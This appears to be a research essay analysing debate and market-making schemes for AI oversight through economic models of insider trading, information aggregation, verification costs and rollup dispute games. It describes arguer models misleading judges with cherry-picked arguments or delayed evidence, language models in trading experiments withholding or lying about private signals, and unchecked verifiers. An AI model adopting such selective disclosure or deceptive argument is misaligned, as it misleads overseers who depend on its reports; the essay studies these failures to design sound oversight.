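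Misleading arguments can also keep changing the forecast. Suppose the question is the sum of 100 numbers, which is about 1,000. The arguer could claim to have picked two numbers at random, 20 and 30, and conclude that the sum is about 2,500, when it chose two of the largest. Hubinger answered that the arguer gains nothing in the long run if a later argument can undo the deception, because the predictor will learn to expect the correction. Shah agreed only if the correction fits within the transcript. If some further argument can always shift the judge, the arguer may have to randomize at any stable point, and the predictor then gives the true answer only some of the time.

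### Letting the arguer quote forecasts

Hubinger's remedy for adding up long lists is to have the arguer quote the predictor's own forecasts for the two halves. This would need only one short argument, however long the list is. Hubinger thought this approach would extend to every problem that a computer can solve at all, a far larger class than NEXP.

Shah objected that forecasts on other subjects could support each other in a circle. Another participant in the discussion hoped that judges would prefer straightforward arguments, such as "the last number is 12 and the predictor gives 143 for the rest, so the sum is 155". A half-trained predictor is right more often about short lists than long ones, so accuracy would spread from short lists to long ones, at least in arithmetic.

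A further comment pointed out that debate could also solve every computable problem if one assumed correct answers to all smaller questions. In practice, the predictor is only usually right, and training can reinforce its errors. Adding 1,000 numbers by halving takes 999 additions. If the predictor independently has a 1 percent chance of getting each one wrong, the chance that it gets them all right is about 1 in 23,000. When errors occur, the judge would accept the sum of two wrong forecasts, and training would reinforce it.

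### Stopping before opinions settle

Wei Dai, another commenter, asked what the predictor would do with a question that takes people far longer to think through than anything in its training. Dai's example was asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. People have argued about that question for centuries without settling it.

If training always stops after a fixed number of rounds, the predictor learns to forecast what the judge believes at that point. On a hard question, that belief may depend mostly on the judge's background and psychology. Fixed stopping would do less harm if judges stayed near 50 percent until they had heard enough, but Dai doubted that most people can. The alternative is to stop only when the forecasts settle and to discard questions that take too long. The predictor then trains only on questions that settle quickly and has to extrapolate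 to the others.

Hubinger intended the second rule but could not say how a trained network would extrapolate. Hubinger guessed that even a predictor that did try to report the judge's eventual opinion would give some average over different stopping times, and thought that current training methods were more likely to produce a deceptive model. Dai was most concerned about urgent decisions with large consequences, such as whether to accept a proposed system of government by AI, where people would need the advice long before their opinions settled.

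A forecast can also settle because the judge has stopped reading. Other commenters imagined a first argument that persuades the judge to accept an extreme answer and ignore everything after it, or a message that makes the judge run out of the room. In either case, no later argument can change the judge's opinion, so the forecast is stable.

### What informed traders do

Economists have studied the slow release of information in financial markets since the 1980s. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models an insider who alone knows what an asset is worth, alongside noise traders who buy and sell at random. Dealers see only the total order, so they can't tell the insider's orders from the random ones. They set the price equal to the asset's expected value given that total.

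Let the dealers' initial estimate be p₀ and the true value v. If each share ordered raises the price by λ, an insider who buys x shares expects a profit of

x(v − p₀ − λx),

which is largest at x = (v − p₀)/(2λ). This moves the price, on average, only halfway to the true value. Suppose the dealers' estimate is $100 with a standard deviation of $10, and the noise traders' net order has a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. In equilibrium λ is then half a cent. If the asset is really worth $110, the insider buys 1,000 shares, pushes the price to about $105 and makes about $5,000. Buying 2,000 shares would push the price to $110 and earn nothing.

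One round of trading therefore leaves half of the original variance. Doubling the noise doubles the insider's orders and profit but does not make prices less informative. With more rounds, the insider spreads trades across them. In the limit of continuous trading, information enters the price at a constant rate, so half the variance remains halfway through and none at the end.

This full disclosure depends on a deadline, because the insider has to use the information before it becomes public. *Insider Trading with Stochastic Valuation* considers an announcement at a random time and points out that the insider then has no urgency to trade on all of the information, so it is unclear whether the price will ever fully reflect it. Market making that stops only when the forecasts settle also has no fixed deadline, and the arguer can influence when it stops.

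Kyle's one-round insider is myopic because it has no later round to save information for, but it still conceals half of what it knows because large orders move the price against it. Hubinger's analogy excludes this by assuming small trades. The arguer avoids the problem differently, because its reward is the movement of the forecast rather than the gap between price and value. If developers rewarded it with real trading profits instead, myopia would no longer guarantee disclosure.

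The other assumption, that there is no spread, also fails when some traders know more than the dealer. *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) showed that informed traders create a spread even if the dealer is indifferent to risk and makes no profit on average.

A simple case shows how large it can be. An asset is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability. A share m of traders know which, and the rest buy or sell at random. With m = 10 percent, 55 of every 100 traders buy if the asset is worth 1, and 45 buy if it is worth 0. An order to buy therefore means a 55 percent chance that the asset is worth 1, and the dealer must charge 0.55 to break even. By the same reasoning the dealer pays 0.45 to sellers, so the spread is 0.10. In general it is

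(1 + m)/2 − (1 − m)/2 = m.

A trader who could raise the probability from 0.50 to 0.53 would lose money by buying at 0.55. A stable price in such a market shows only that nobody has an argument worth more than the spread, so small errors can persist.

The predictor isn't trading for profit, so it has no reason to set a spread. It loses nothing when the arguer earns a reward, and its training penalizes only inaccurate forecasts. It should still learn to discount one-sided arguments, as Kyle's dealers discount a large order, so a version of price impact remains.

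A more serious difference is that these trading models fix the asset's value before trading begins. In market making, the forecast is of the judge's final opinion, which the arguer changes by arguing.

### When several traders hold parts of the answer

Kyle's insider knows everything relevant. If several traders each hold part of the information, they also have to learn from one another's trades. Ostrovsky (2012) found in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* that if an asset is "separable", its price approaches the value implied by all the traders' combined information in every equilibrium, even when a few large traders act strategically. If the asset isn't separable, there are initial beliefs and an equilibrium for which the price doesn't approach that value.

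Suppose two traders each see a different fair coin, and an asset pays $1 if the coins match. Whether a trader sees heads or tails, they think there is a 50 percent chance of a match. At a price of 50 cents neither has a reason to trade, so the price stays there, although together they know the answer. The same thing happens when a question depends on whether an odd number of switches is on. An asset that pays only if both coins are heads doesn't have this problem, because anyone who sees tails knows it is worthless and sells.

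Formally, an asset is non-separable if there are some beliefs and a price v such that its value varies among the possible states, but every trader's own expectation of that value equals v in each of those states. The condition has to cover all possible beliefs because trading keeps ruling out states, and the price could get stuck at any point.

Ostrovsky also gives a test. For any price, there must be a way to assign a number to each thing a trader might see, so that the numbers for what the traders actually see add up to a positive total when the asset is worth more than the price and a negative total when it is worth less. The matching-coins example fails this test. The totals for heads-heads and tails-tails would have to be positive, and those for heads-tails and tails-heads negative, but each pair of totals adds up the same four numbers.

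A more complicated asset, which pays if exactly two of three yes-or-no facts are yes, passes the test when each trader sees two of the facts. Let a trader contribute −1 after seeing two yeses, +4 after seeing one, and −10 after seeing none.

| Facts that are yes | Contributions | Total | Asset pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1, −1, −1 | −3 | No |
| 2 | +4, +4, −1 | +7 | Yes |
| 1 | +4, +4, −10 | −2 | No |
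| 0 | −10, −10, −10 | −30 | No |

Assets that pay in only one state are always separable, and so are assets whose value is the sum of the traders' signals. Every asset is separable when there is only one informed trader, so this condition doesn't limit Hubinger's design, which has one arguer. The condition would matter if developers used several arguers with different evidence.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that traders disclose information quickly. The main model has infinitely many rounds of trading within a fixed period, and the price converges only as the period ends. With finitely many rounds and several strategic traders, Ostrovsky's result requires an additional condition on the equilibrium.

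Earlier work on prediction markets, which Ostrovsky summarizes, shows that traders' incentive to wait depends on how their signals are related. If the signals are independent readings of the same fact, like two laboratory tests for one disease, it is an equilibrium for traders to reveal their beliefs immediately. This is generally not an equilibrium if the signals are independent parts of an answer, like the two halves of a safe's combination. In that case, Dimitrov and Sami found that, without discounting, no equilibrium guarantees that all uncertainty disappears after any finite number of rounds.

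Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) point out that small changes in what traders know can also destroy separability. As a remedy, they let traders acquire further signals. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) show that separable assets can fail to aggregate information if some traders have imprecise beliefs and dislike ambiguity, and that the starting price then affects the outcome.

### Language models trading on private signals

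In Ostrovsky's model, traders can draw correct conclusions from one another's trades, however complicated the reasoning. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested whether language models can do this. Three models took turns trading on whether a company's profits would exceed a target. The answer depended on three yes-or-no signals. The price followed an automatic scoring rule, under which a trader who wants the most profit from the current round should move the price to their own probability estimate.

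The problem had four versions, all with separable assets. In the hard one, the answer is yes only if all three signals are yes, and each trader sees one signal. Here, all three are yes. The first trader should set the price at 0.25, the chance that the other two signals are both yes. A first trader who saw a no would have set it at 0, so the second trader can infer the first signal and raise the price to 0.5. The third should then raise it to 1.

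The hardest version is the asset from the table above, which pays if exactly two signals are yes. Again all three are yes, so the correct price is 0. Each trader sees the other two signals but not their own. The first trader sees two yeses and sets the price at 0.5, which reveals that the second and third signals aren't both no. The second trader also leaves it at 0.5. If the third signal had been no, the second trader would have known the answer and moved the price to 0 or 1. The third trader should therefore conclude from the unchanged price that their own signal is yes, and sell.

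In January 2026, Galanis ran 1,772 markets with eight models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others, in twelve teams. The median market put a probability close to 1 on the correct answer in the two easier versions, 0.73 in the hard one and 0.5 in the hardest. In the hardest version, the price often settled without revealing anything, so it is risky to assume that a stable forecast includes all the information. Galanis compares the models' limit with experiments on people, most of whom manage no more than two steps of reasoning about what others know.

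Markets with 3, 6 and 9 rounds did not differ significantly in accuracy. This is limited evidence that the number of rounds doesn't matter, because the test could reliably detect only changes of about 2 units in average log error, or roughly a sevenfold change in the probability of the correct answer. The estimated improvement with six rounds was 1.8 units, which was significant under less cautious statistical assumptions. However, the median market in the hardest version clearly still failed with extra rounds.

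In half of the set-ups, the models could also post public comments. They wrote about 84 words in their private notes and 40 in public. Another model judged whether each comment revealed the trader's signal, withheld it or lied about it. Allowing comments did not significantly improve accuracy. The models revealed their signals most in rounds 3, 6 and 9. They do not seem to have been waiting until secrecy was no longer useful, because in nine-round markets they also revealed more in round 6, when that round's trader still had a turn left, and the first two traders did not reveal more on their own last turns.

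These models withheld information without planning ahead, which is a different problem from the one Hubinger and Christiano had in mind. Galanis told some models to maximize only the current round's profit and others to maximize profit over all rounds, and the two groups concealed almost the same amount. Asking an arguer to be myopic may therefore not make it disclose what it knows.

Galanis ran another 576 markets in April 2026 with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows the share of these markets that ended within 0.1 of the correct price, alongside the share for the four January teams that scored highest on a general index of model ability.

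| Version | Best January teams | April teams |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | 22.2% | 16.7% |

In the hardest version, the April models were confidently wrong in 10 percent of markets, compared with 30 percent for all the January teams. But 66 percent of their markets ended with a price close to 0.5, up from 38 percent. For oversight, an uninformative price is better than a confidently wrong one if users read 0.5 as "unknown". Stronger models have appeared since April and may do better.

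### Language models as predictor and arguer

Galanis's traders faced a fixed truth and an automatic price, so the experiment tests whether markets combine information. It does not test Hubinger's procedure. Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing that procedure in *From Competition to Coordination*. They prompted one model to give an answer with a probability, and a second copy of it to write the argument that would shift this probability most. The first copy then answered again. The exchange stopped after ten answers, or earlier if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other.

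The experiments compared the accuracy of first and final answers from 16 GPT, Qwen and Llama models on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics. Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 percentage points on average for the Qwen models. The average change ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 2.7 for the GPT models, and from a loss of 0.9 to a gain of 5 for the Llama models. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. Mid-sized models had the largest gains, such as 20 points for Qwen 14B on questions about justice, while GPT-4.1 never gained more than 2.5 points.

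These gains are weak evidence for market making. The model gets several more rounds of computation before its final answer than before its first, so some of the improvement might come from the chance to reconsider. A fair comparison would have the model revise its answer equally often without an arguer. Gho and colleagues also report that market making's accuracy was up to 8 percent higher than debate's, but that debate sometimes produced larger gains over its own starting point.

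Their stopping rule is also loose. Probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 lie within 0.2 of each other, so the exchange would stop even though the forecast was still falling steadily. An arguer that released its evidence slowly could trigger the rule before presenting its strongest argument.

More importantly, the experiment leaves out the disputed parts of the proposal. No judge reads the arguments, so the first copy answers the question directly instead of forecasting a judge's opinion. Neither copy is trained on a reward, so the arguer cannot learn that randomness or delay increases its reward. Gho and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed good faith from both copies and did not test deceptive ones.

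Shah's coin example would be a more direct test and easier to run. It needs only two small networks and a simulated judge who counts each hidden coin as half a head, and it would show whether the forecast converges to the true number of heads. Shah said in the 2020 discussion that they might write the code for it.

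## When checking costs more than it pays

Neither Ostrovsky's trading model nor Hubinger's market making accounts for the effort of getting information. Ostrovsky's traders begin with their signals, and Hubinger's arguer earns the same reward for an argument however much work went into finding it. In practice, people leave a claim unchecked if the time or computing power needed to check it is worth more to them than the reward.

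### Why some error has to remain

Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, asked whether a price could reflect everything traders can pay to learn. In their model, anyone who pays c learns part of an asset's future return, and everyone else sees only the price.

1. Suppose that some traders pay c and that the price reveals everything they learn.
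2. Traders who paid nothing can read the same information from the price and do just as well.
3. Each trader who pays would therefore gain by stopping, so nobody pays.
4. If nobody pays, the price reveals nothing, and a single trader could profit by paying, as long as c is not too large.

Neither situation is stable, so no equilibrium exists without noise. If the supply of the asset varies randomly, a high price may reflect either good news or a shortage, so the traders who paid for information keep some of their advantage. People then switch between paying and not paying until neither choice is better than the other.

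With normally distributed returns and a constant aversion to risk a, the share of the learnable information that the price fails to convey is

1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1)/n,

where ρ is the correlation between the price and the learnable part of the return, and n is the variance of that part divided by the variance of the rest. If n = 1 and ac = 0.05, about 10.5 percent of the information is missing. Halving the cost reduces this to 5.1 percent. The amount of noise does not appear in the formula. More noise makes information more profitable, so more traders buy it, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly.

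The same free-riding can happen without a market. A user who sees that nobody has challenged a model's answer may assume that somebody else checked it, and if every user assumes this, nobody checks the answer.

### Why informed traders won't bet with each other

The noise has to come from people who trade for some other reason, such as insurance or entertainment. *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) proves a **no-trade theorem** for markets without them. If traders dislike risk, agree on how to interpret evidence, and have already made every trade that was worthwhile for other reasons, new private information gives them no reason to trade. The theorem also assumes that they all know the others accept a proposed trade, know that the others know this, and so on.

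In their example, two traders consider an even one-dollar bet. The first wins if a claim is true, and the second wins if it is false. Five situations are possible, and each trader can only partly tell them apart.

| Situation | Probability | Chance that the claim is true | First trader knows it is | Second trader knows it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
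| 3 | 10% | 50% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 20% | 75% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

In situation 3, the first trader thinks the claim is two-thirds likely to be true, the second thinks it is two-thirds likely to be false, and both want to bet. But the second trader would refuse in situation 1, so if the first trader knows only that the situation is 1 or 2 and the second accepts, it must be 2, where the first trader usually loses. The first trader therefore refuses when the situation could be 1 or 2. By the same reasoning, the second refuses when it could be 4 or 5. If both accept now, they can infer that the situation is 3 and that each is equally likely to win, and anyone who dislikes risk turns down such a bet.

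*No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (Galanis, 2025) gives a version of the no-trade theorem that doesn't require traders to start with the same beliefs. If everyone knows that one trader always knows the asset's true value, nobody else will trade with that trader. An AI system known to have seen the answer therefore couldn't sell its knowledge in an ordinary market.

Real markets are busy anyway. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, notes that betting seems irrational for most participants but produces good forecasts. The Iowa Electronic Markets were more accurate than major opinion polls in 451 of 591 comparisons. The losing bettors pay for this accuracy. Nechepurenko (2026), in *ForesightFlow*, cites an estimate that traders made about $143 million in anomalous profits over two years on the prediction market Polymarket.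 Developers who fill a market with well-trained models can't rely on foolish bets, so they must fund the market themselves.

### What a subsidy buys

Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule is the standard way to pay such a subsidy. Each trader replaces the current forecast with a new one. If outcome i occurs, a trader who moved its probability from p_i to q_i receives

b ln q_i − b ln p_i,

and owes money if this is negative. The operator chooses b, which sets the size of the stakes.

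Each trader's second term cancels the previous trader's first term, so the operator's total payment depends only on the first and last forecasts. If the market starts with equal probabilities for n outcomes, the operator can lose at most b ln n, however many people trade. It loses that much if the last forecast gives the correct outcome a probability of 1.

A trader who believes the probabilities are q, and moves the forecast there from p, expects to earn

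b × [q_1 ln(q_1/p_1) + … + q_n ln(q_n/p_n)].

The sum in brackets is the relative entropy of q to p, the same KL divergence that Hubinger uses to reward the arguer for free-text answers. It is positive whenever q differs from p, so anyone who disagrees with the forecast expects a profit. The no-trade theorem doesn't apply because the operator takes the other side of every bet and expects to lose.

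Suppose the forecast for a yes-or-no question is 0.5, and a check that costs 1 would lead a trader to believe 0.6. The relative entropy is

0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.020,

so b has to be about 50 before the check pays for itself. The operator then risks losing up to about 34. With b = 40 the trader would earn only 0.81, and the forecast would stay at 0.5. The trader must decide before knowing the result, but the sum is the same if the check is equally likely to lead to 0.6 or 0.4.

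| Belief after the check | Smallest b that covers a cost of 1 | Operator's largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 5,000 | 3,500 |
| 0.55 | 200 | 138 |
| 0.60 | 50 | 34 |
| 0.90 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 1.00 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

Near 0.5, the operator must quadruple the subsidy to get errors half as large corrected. The cost of checking, like a spread between buying and selling prices, leaves some errors too small for anyone to have a reason to correct.

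These values of b are minimums for a trader who doesn't mind risk. At b = 50, moving the forecast to 0.6 gains 9.1 if the answer is yes and loses 11.2 if it is no. The average gain is 1, which only covers the cost of the check. The rule also rewards only the first person to run a given check, because anyone who repeats it finds the forecast already at 0.6.

Checks pay less as the AI system becomes more reliable. If the forecast probability that an answer is correct is 0.99, a conclusive check earns 0.056b on average, so b must be at least 18 for the check to earn 1. At a forecast of 0.999, b must be about 126. The operator still expects to pay only 1 per answer, but it owes about 870 in the rare case that an answer is wrong.

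The subsidy seems to reach the people it is meant for. Galanis describes a study by Bossaerts and colleagues of prediction markets that used this rule. Informed traders were a small minority, but only they earned the profits that the theory predicts for them, and markets that included them produced better forecasts.

Galanis and Mikhalishchev let the traders in Ostrovsky's model buy a signal before each trade. If an asset has a different value in every possible state, its price always approaches the true value once the signal costs less than some threshold, whatever the traders knew at the start. A small drop in that cost can therefore be enough to stop a market from ever settling on a wrong price, whereas the average opinion in a poll improves only gradually as the cost falls.

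This result mostly doesn't help with yes-or-no questions, because many states share the same answer. An asset that pays if two coins match, for example, is worth 1 in two states and 0 in the other two. Galanis and Mikhalishchev prove that the price of such an asset may stay wrong at any signal cost above zero. If both traders start out almost certain that the coins match, resolving the remaining doubt can be worth less to them than a signal costs.

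### Paying for evidence as well as forecasts

A price also doesn't show why traders believe it. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) changes Hanson's rule so that b falls as traders submit good evidence. Suppose the forecast is 0.5 and new evidence lowers b from 50 to 45. A trader who submits that evidence without changing the forecast receives 5 × ln 2, or about 3.5, whatever the answer is. The operator's largest possible loss is the same as if b had stayed at its starting value.

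The payment is largest when the market is most uncertain, and it uses up part of the reward for later corrections. Once b is 45, a check that would move a forecast from 0.5 to 0.6 earns 0.91 and no longer covers its cost of 1, unless it also produces evidence that the market will pay for. Hossain and colleagues assume that traders already hold their evidence, so their proof that traders will submit all of it doesn't show that anyone would pay to collect it.

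They also propose a way to settle questions that no future event will decide, such as which language model is better at a task. The market stops after K pieces of evidence and draws the winner at random, with better odds for the alternative that more of the evidence supports. The randomness limits what a trader can gain by withholding evidence, but it can also make the result unreliable. Suppose there are two alternatives and one trader holds a tenth of the evidence. Keeping that trader's influence on the odds below the proposal's limit of 0.1 can require so much randomness that an alternative supported by all the evidence wins only 73 percent of the time.

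### Cheating that never reaches zero

The same problem appears between a prover and a verifier. Suppose the verifier earns R for catching a false claim and pays c for each check, and the prover cheats on a share π of its claims. A check then earns πR − c on average. If π is above c/R, the verifier checks everything and the prover does better to stop cheating. If π is below c/R, the verifier checks nothing and the prover does better to cheat every time. The only equilibrium has

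π = c/R,

which is never zero. Economists call this an inspection game.

The prover also has to be indifferent between cheating and honesty. If it gains g from an undetected cheat and pays a fine f when caught, the verifier must check a share g/(g + f) of the claims. With c = 1, R = 20, g = 10 and f = 20, the prover cheats 5 percent of the time, the verifier checks a third of the claims, and 3.3 percent of all claims are false and undetected. Doubling both the reward and the fine to 40 halves the cheating to 2.5 percent. But the verifier then checks only a fifth of the claims, so 2 percent of all claims are still false and undetected.

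Blockchain researchers call this the **verifier's dilemma**. *opML* (2024) describes the problem for AI outputs, in a system where machine-learning models run outside a blockchain and their results can be disputed on it. If the party that submits results cheats rarely enough, a rational validator never checks and so never catches the cheating.

### Dispute games with real money

Blockchains use a close relative of debate based on refereed delegation of computation, which Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum developed. A client gives the same computation to two or more servers. If their answers differ, the client has them find the first step on which they differ by repeatedly halving the disputed part of the computation, as in debate. The client then redoes only that step. The client gets the right answer as long as one server is honest. As in doubly-efficient debate, obfuscated arguments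 can't arise, because an honest server has run the whole computation.

*A Secure Sequencer and Data Availability Committee for Rollups (Extended Version)* (2025) explains that optimistic rollups use dispute games of this kind. A rollup processes transactions outside the Ethereum blockchain to save money, and someone posts the resulting balances on Ethereum with a deposit. The result stands unless somebody challenges it in time. According to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025), the challenge window is usually about seven days because an attacker might block a challenger's messages, and the Ethereum community believes nobody could do this for more than a week without users intervening.

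The rollup Arbitrum recently changed its dispute rules by adopting a protocol called BoLD. Before, an honest party had to defend a correct claim against each challenger in turn, so an attacker with many accounts could cause long delays. According to Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD*, one honest party can now answer all challengers at once, and challenges finish within a 6.4-day window. The Block's *Offchain Labs releases Arbitrum BoLD on mainnet for permissionless validation* gives a limit of about 12 days for resolving a dispute and reports that anyone may now take part. Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* says participants still face computing costs, transaction fees and extra deposits for certain moves, though people who disagree with a claim can pool their money to challenge it.

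Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, estimate how often false claims should occur in such a system. Their checker also loses a deposit L if a false claim gets through, so the equilibrium cheating rate is c/(R + L). They assume a checking cost of $1, a $1 million deposit from whoever posts the claim, a $100,000 deposit from the checker, and $1 billion that a successful cheat could steal. At equilibrium, one claim in 1.1 million is false, and the checker examines 99.9 percent of claims.

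At one claim an hour, that is one false claim in about 125 years. A rollup with attentive checkers should therefore go for decades without a genuine challenge. An unwatched rollup might too, if nobody has attacked it yet, so the number of challenges is almost useless for judging whether the checkers are doing their job.

Adding checkers makes the equilibrium worse. With twelve instead of one, each expects to share the reward, so it checks only 44 percent of the time. The chance that at least one checks stays at 99.9 percent, but the rate of false claims rises almost sixfold. Mamageishvili and Felten conclude that a rollup should have as few checkers as possible, apart from spares for those that go offline.

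The reward may also go to the cheat. *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (Lee, Nguyen and Lee, 2025) considers a cheat who challenges its own false claim from a second account. If only the first valid challenger gets paid, and the cheat can sell first place in line, its second account can always outbid the others because the cheat is paying itself. Every honest challenger then loses what it spent finding the fraud. An outside auction for first place doesn't help much, since bidding uses up the winner's profit.

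Lee and colleagues recommend rewarding every valid challenger and destroying part of the deposit, so that a cheat can't recover it all. Suppose 100 challengers each pay 10 to find the fraud and 40 to prove it. The rewards must total at least 5,000 for them to break even. If 40 of them work for the cheat, and the designer wants the cheat's side to lose at least 70 percent of a 10,000 deposit, the rewards can total at most 7,500. Any total from 5,000 to 7,500 therefore meets both aims. The advantage of rewarding everyone is that challengers no longer compete to be first. It doesn't lower the total reward needed, since a single prize awarded by a fair lottery would need to be only 1,040, enough to cover 100 searches and one proof.

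### Keeping checkers at work

Random audits can eliminate cheating if the verifier commits to them. In the earlier example, a prover that gains 10 and risks a fine of 20 stops cheating once the verifier checks slightly more than a third of its claims. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier as leader. The commitment must be binding because, once the prover stops cheating, the verifier would save money by no longer checking.

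The calculation assumes that a check always catches cheating. If a check catches it with probability s, even checking every claim deters cheating only when s is at least g/(g + f). FBS debate with ρ = 4 and d = 3 may catch a lie only once in 64 debates, so the fine would have to be at least 63 times the gain. No fine would be large enough for an obfuscated argument about a large RSA number.

The operator can plant false claims for the verifier to find. If it plants them at a rate above c/R, the expected reward for checking always exceeds its cost, and a prover that knows this has no reason to cheat. The operator has to pay the reward for each planted error. With errors planted in 5 percent of claims and a reward of 20, that averages 1 per claim, which equals the full cost of checking. The planted errors must also look like real ones, or the verifier will learn to search only for the planted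 ones. The same difficulty defeated the proposal to test Alice with problems whose answers Bob secretly knows.

The operator can instead pay for effort directly, provided it can tell whether the effort took place. Mamageishvili and Felten designed a test for this:

1. The party making a claim publishes a random challenge but not the result of the computation.
2. The checker combines the challenge with a private key and the result it has computed, and puts them through a hash function, which scrambles them into a number.
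3. If the number falls below a threshold, the checker must post a reply. Otherwise it must stay silent.
4. The checker loses its deposit if it replies or stays silent wrongly.

A checker can't tell whether to reply without computing the result. The threshold determines how often a reply is due, so the operator can make replies rare and pay a large sum for each one. On average, the operator pays at least the cost of checking, plus some compensation for the money that checkers tie up in deposits.

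| Arrangement (c = 1, R = 20, g = 10, f = 20) | Claims on which the prover cheats | Claims checked | Operator's cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for catches only | 5% | 33% | 0 |
| Committed random audits | 0% | just over 33% | 0.33 |
| Planted errors | 0% | 100% | about 1 |
| Tests of attention | 0% | 100% | about 1 |

*Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) finds that a validator with little or nothing at stake will almost never search for errors. Raising the checker's deposit also reduces cheating, but it ties up more money and may drive honest checkers away.

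### Where the cost matters for AI oversight

This friction matters least during training, when the developer runs both models, pays for their computation and decides how much each one uses. Neither model can opt out or gain anything by skipping a check. The problem returns if the developer subtracts a penalty for computation from the reward. If a critic earns 1 for catching a lie and loses 0.01 for each check, checking lowers its average reward when fewer than 1 percent of answers are lies.

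Human judges do bear the cost of checking. Suppose a careful check takes $30 worth of a judge's time and the model is right 99 percent of the time. A judge who approves every answer without reading it will also be right 99 percent of the time. A bonus for each error caught would have to exceed $3,000 to make checking worthwhile. If the developer plants enough errors to make a tenth of the answers wrong, a bonus of $300 is enough, though the average cost per answer is still $30. Paying by the hour costs the same but requires a way to tell whether the judge has read the answer. The hash test doesn't help here, because it needs a computation with one exact result, and two conscientious people may judge an essay differently.

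Developers can reduce c by training models to write answers that are easier to check, though this makes the answers somewhat less accurate. They can also have cheaper AI models do the checking. Hossain and colleagues propose this for evidence, with people staking money to dispute a verdict.

Deployed AI systems most closely resemble the rollups. Users of doubly-efficient debate rely on Bob to object to errors, but the company that runs him can save money by running him on fewer answers. When he doesn't object, users can't tell whether he checked the answer. *Looking for Attention* (2025) makes the same point about rollups, whose dispute procedures all assume that at least one honest validator is watching. It proposes randomized attention tests. A regulator could similarly test a company's Bob by submitting answers with known errors.

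An outside auditor who depends on the developer for future work may share the developer's interest in finding no faults, or only small ones. If the developer pays its fines to that auditor, it may get part of the money back through cheaper audits, so at least some of each fine should go to someone else.

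## When the judge or one of the debaters sees less

A judge can't check a claim against evidence they haven't seen, however much time they spend. Suppose two models debate the safety of a drug that has been tested in five trials. The judge may not have read the trials, although both debaters have. One debater may have read only three of them. Or a debater who has read all five may show the judge only the two that went well. Debate handles this selective disclosure well if the opponent has read the same trials, but much less well if it hasn't.

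### Why rivals disclose

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies people who may withhold evidence but can't forge it. A sceptical judge may not need a second party to learn the truth. Suppose a company knows its drug's safety score, from 1 to 10, and can either prove it or stay silent. If a regulator treats silence as an average score of 5.5, every company with a 6 or more proves its score. Silence then suggests an average of 3, so companies with a 4 or 5 prove theirs too. This continues until only a company with a 1 gains nothing by proving its score.

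The regulator has to know what the company wants and that it has the score. A judge who knows neither, and takes evidence at face value, can rely on competition instead. If two parties want opposite verdicts and both hold all the evidence, either can get the verdict the full evidence supports by showing the judge all of it. Since one side's gain is the other's loss, neither can do better. Competition alone isn't enough, because two companies that sell the same kind of drug may both keep quiet about a side effect.

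The argument also requires evidence that the judge can verify. If the parties could forge trials, each could answer a real trial with an invented one. The judge must also have time to see all the relevant evidence, which was the difficulty in Kovařík and Carey's debates with a limited number of facts.

### Paying for persuasion

A single adviser has no rival to fill in what it leaves out. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, give an example with three probabilities. Suppose the question is whether a drug works, and the judge initially puts the probability at 0.1. The adviser knows that patients in a trial recovered, which would raise the judge's estimate to 0.4, and that the trial had no control group. A judge who knew both facts would settle on 0.2.

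Suppose the adviser's reward is the improvement in the judge's log score, as in Hanson's rule. If the drug works, the adviser gets ln(0.4/0.1), or about 1.39, for mentioning only the recoveries and ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.69, for mentioning both facts. A judge who has to set the reward before learning whether the drug works would average over both outcomes using their new belief. The adviser would then get 0.31 for the recoveries alone and 0.04 for both facts, which is about a seventh as much instead of half. In both cases, the adviser gets more by leaving out the control group, without saying anything false.

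A sceptical judge could infer the missing context from the adviser's silence. In Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's example, that context is favourable two times out of three, in which case disclosing it would raise the estimate to 0.5. An adviser with favourable context would therefore mention it, so the judge should take silence to mean the context is unfavourable and set the estimate at 0.2. But the judge can make this inference only if they know there is a further fact to ask about.

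### Recursive inspection

Markets for information have a related problem. Buyers can't tell what a piece of information is worth until they have seen it, and then they no longer need to pay. An earlier proposal, the Information Bazaar, has a language model read the offers and choose which to buy on the buyer's behalf. That model can still be misled by an offer that omits context. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore let it ask the market for help with the purchase as well:

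1. The buyer posts a decision, and sellers offer relevant information at a price.
2. The buyer's model reads the offers. Before choosing, it posts that choice as a new question, and sellers offer information about the offers.
3. Step 2 repeats to a depth fixed in advance.
4. The model makes the deepest purchase first and works back to the original decision, keeping everything it has bought.

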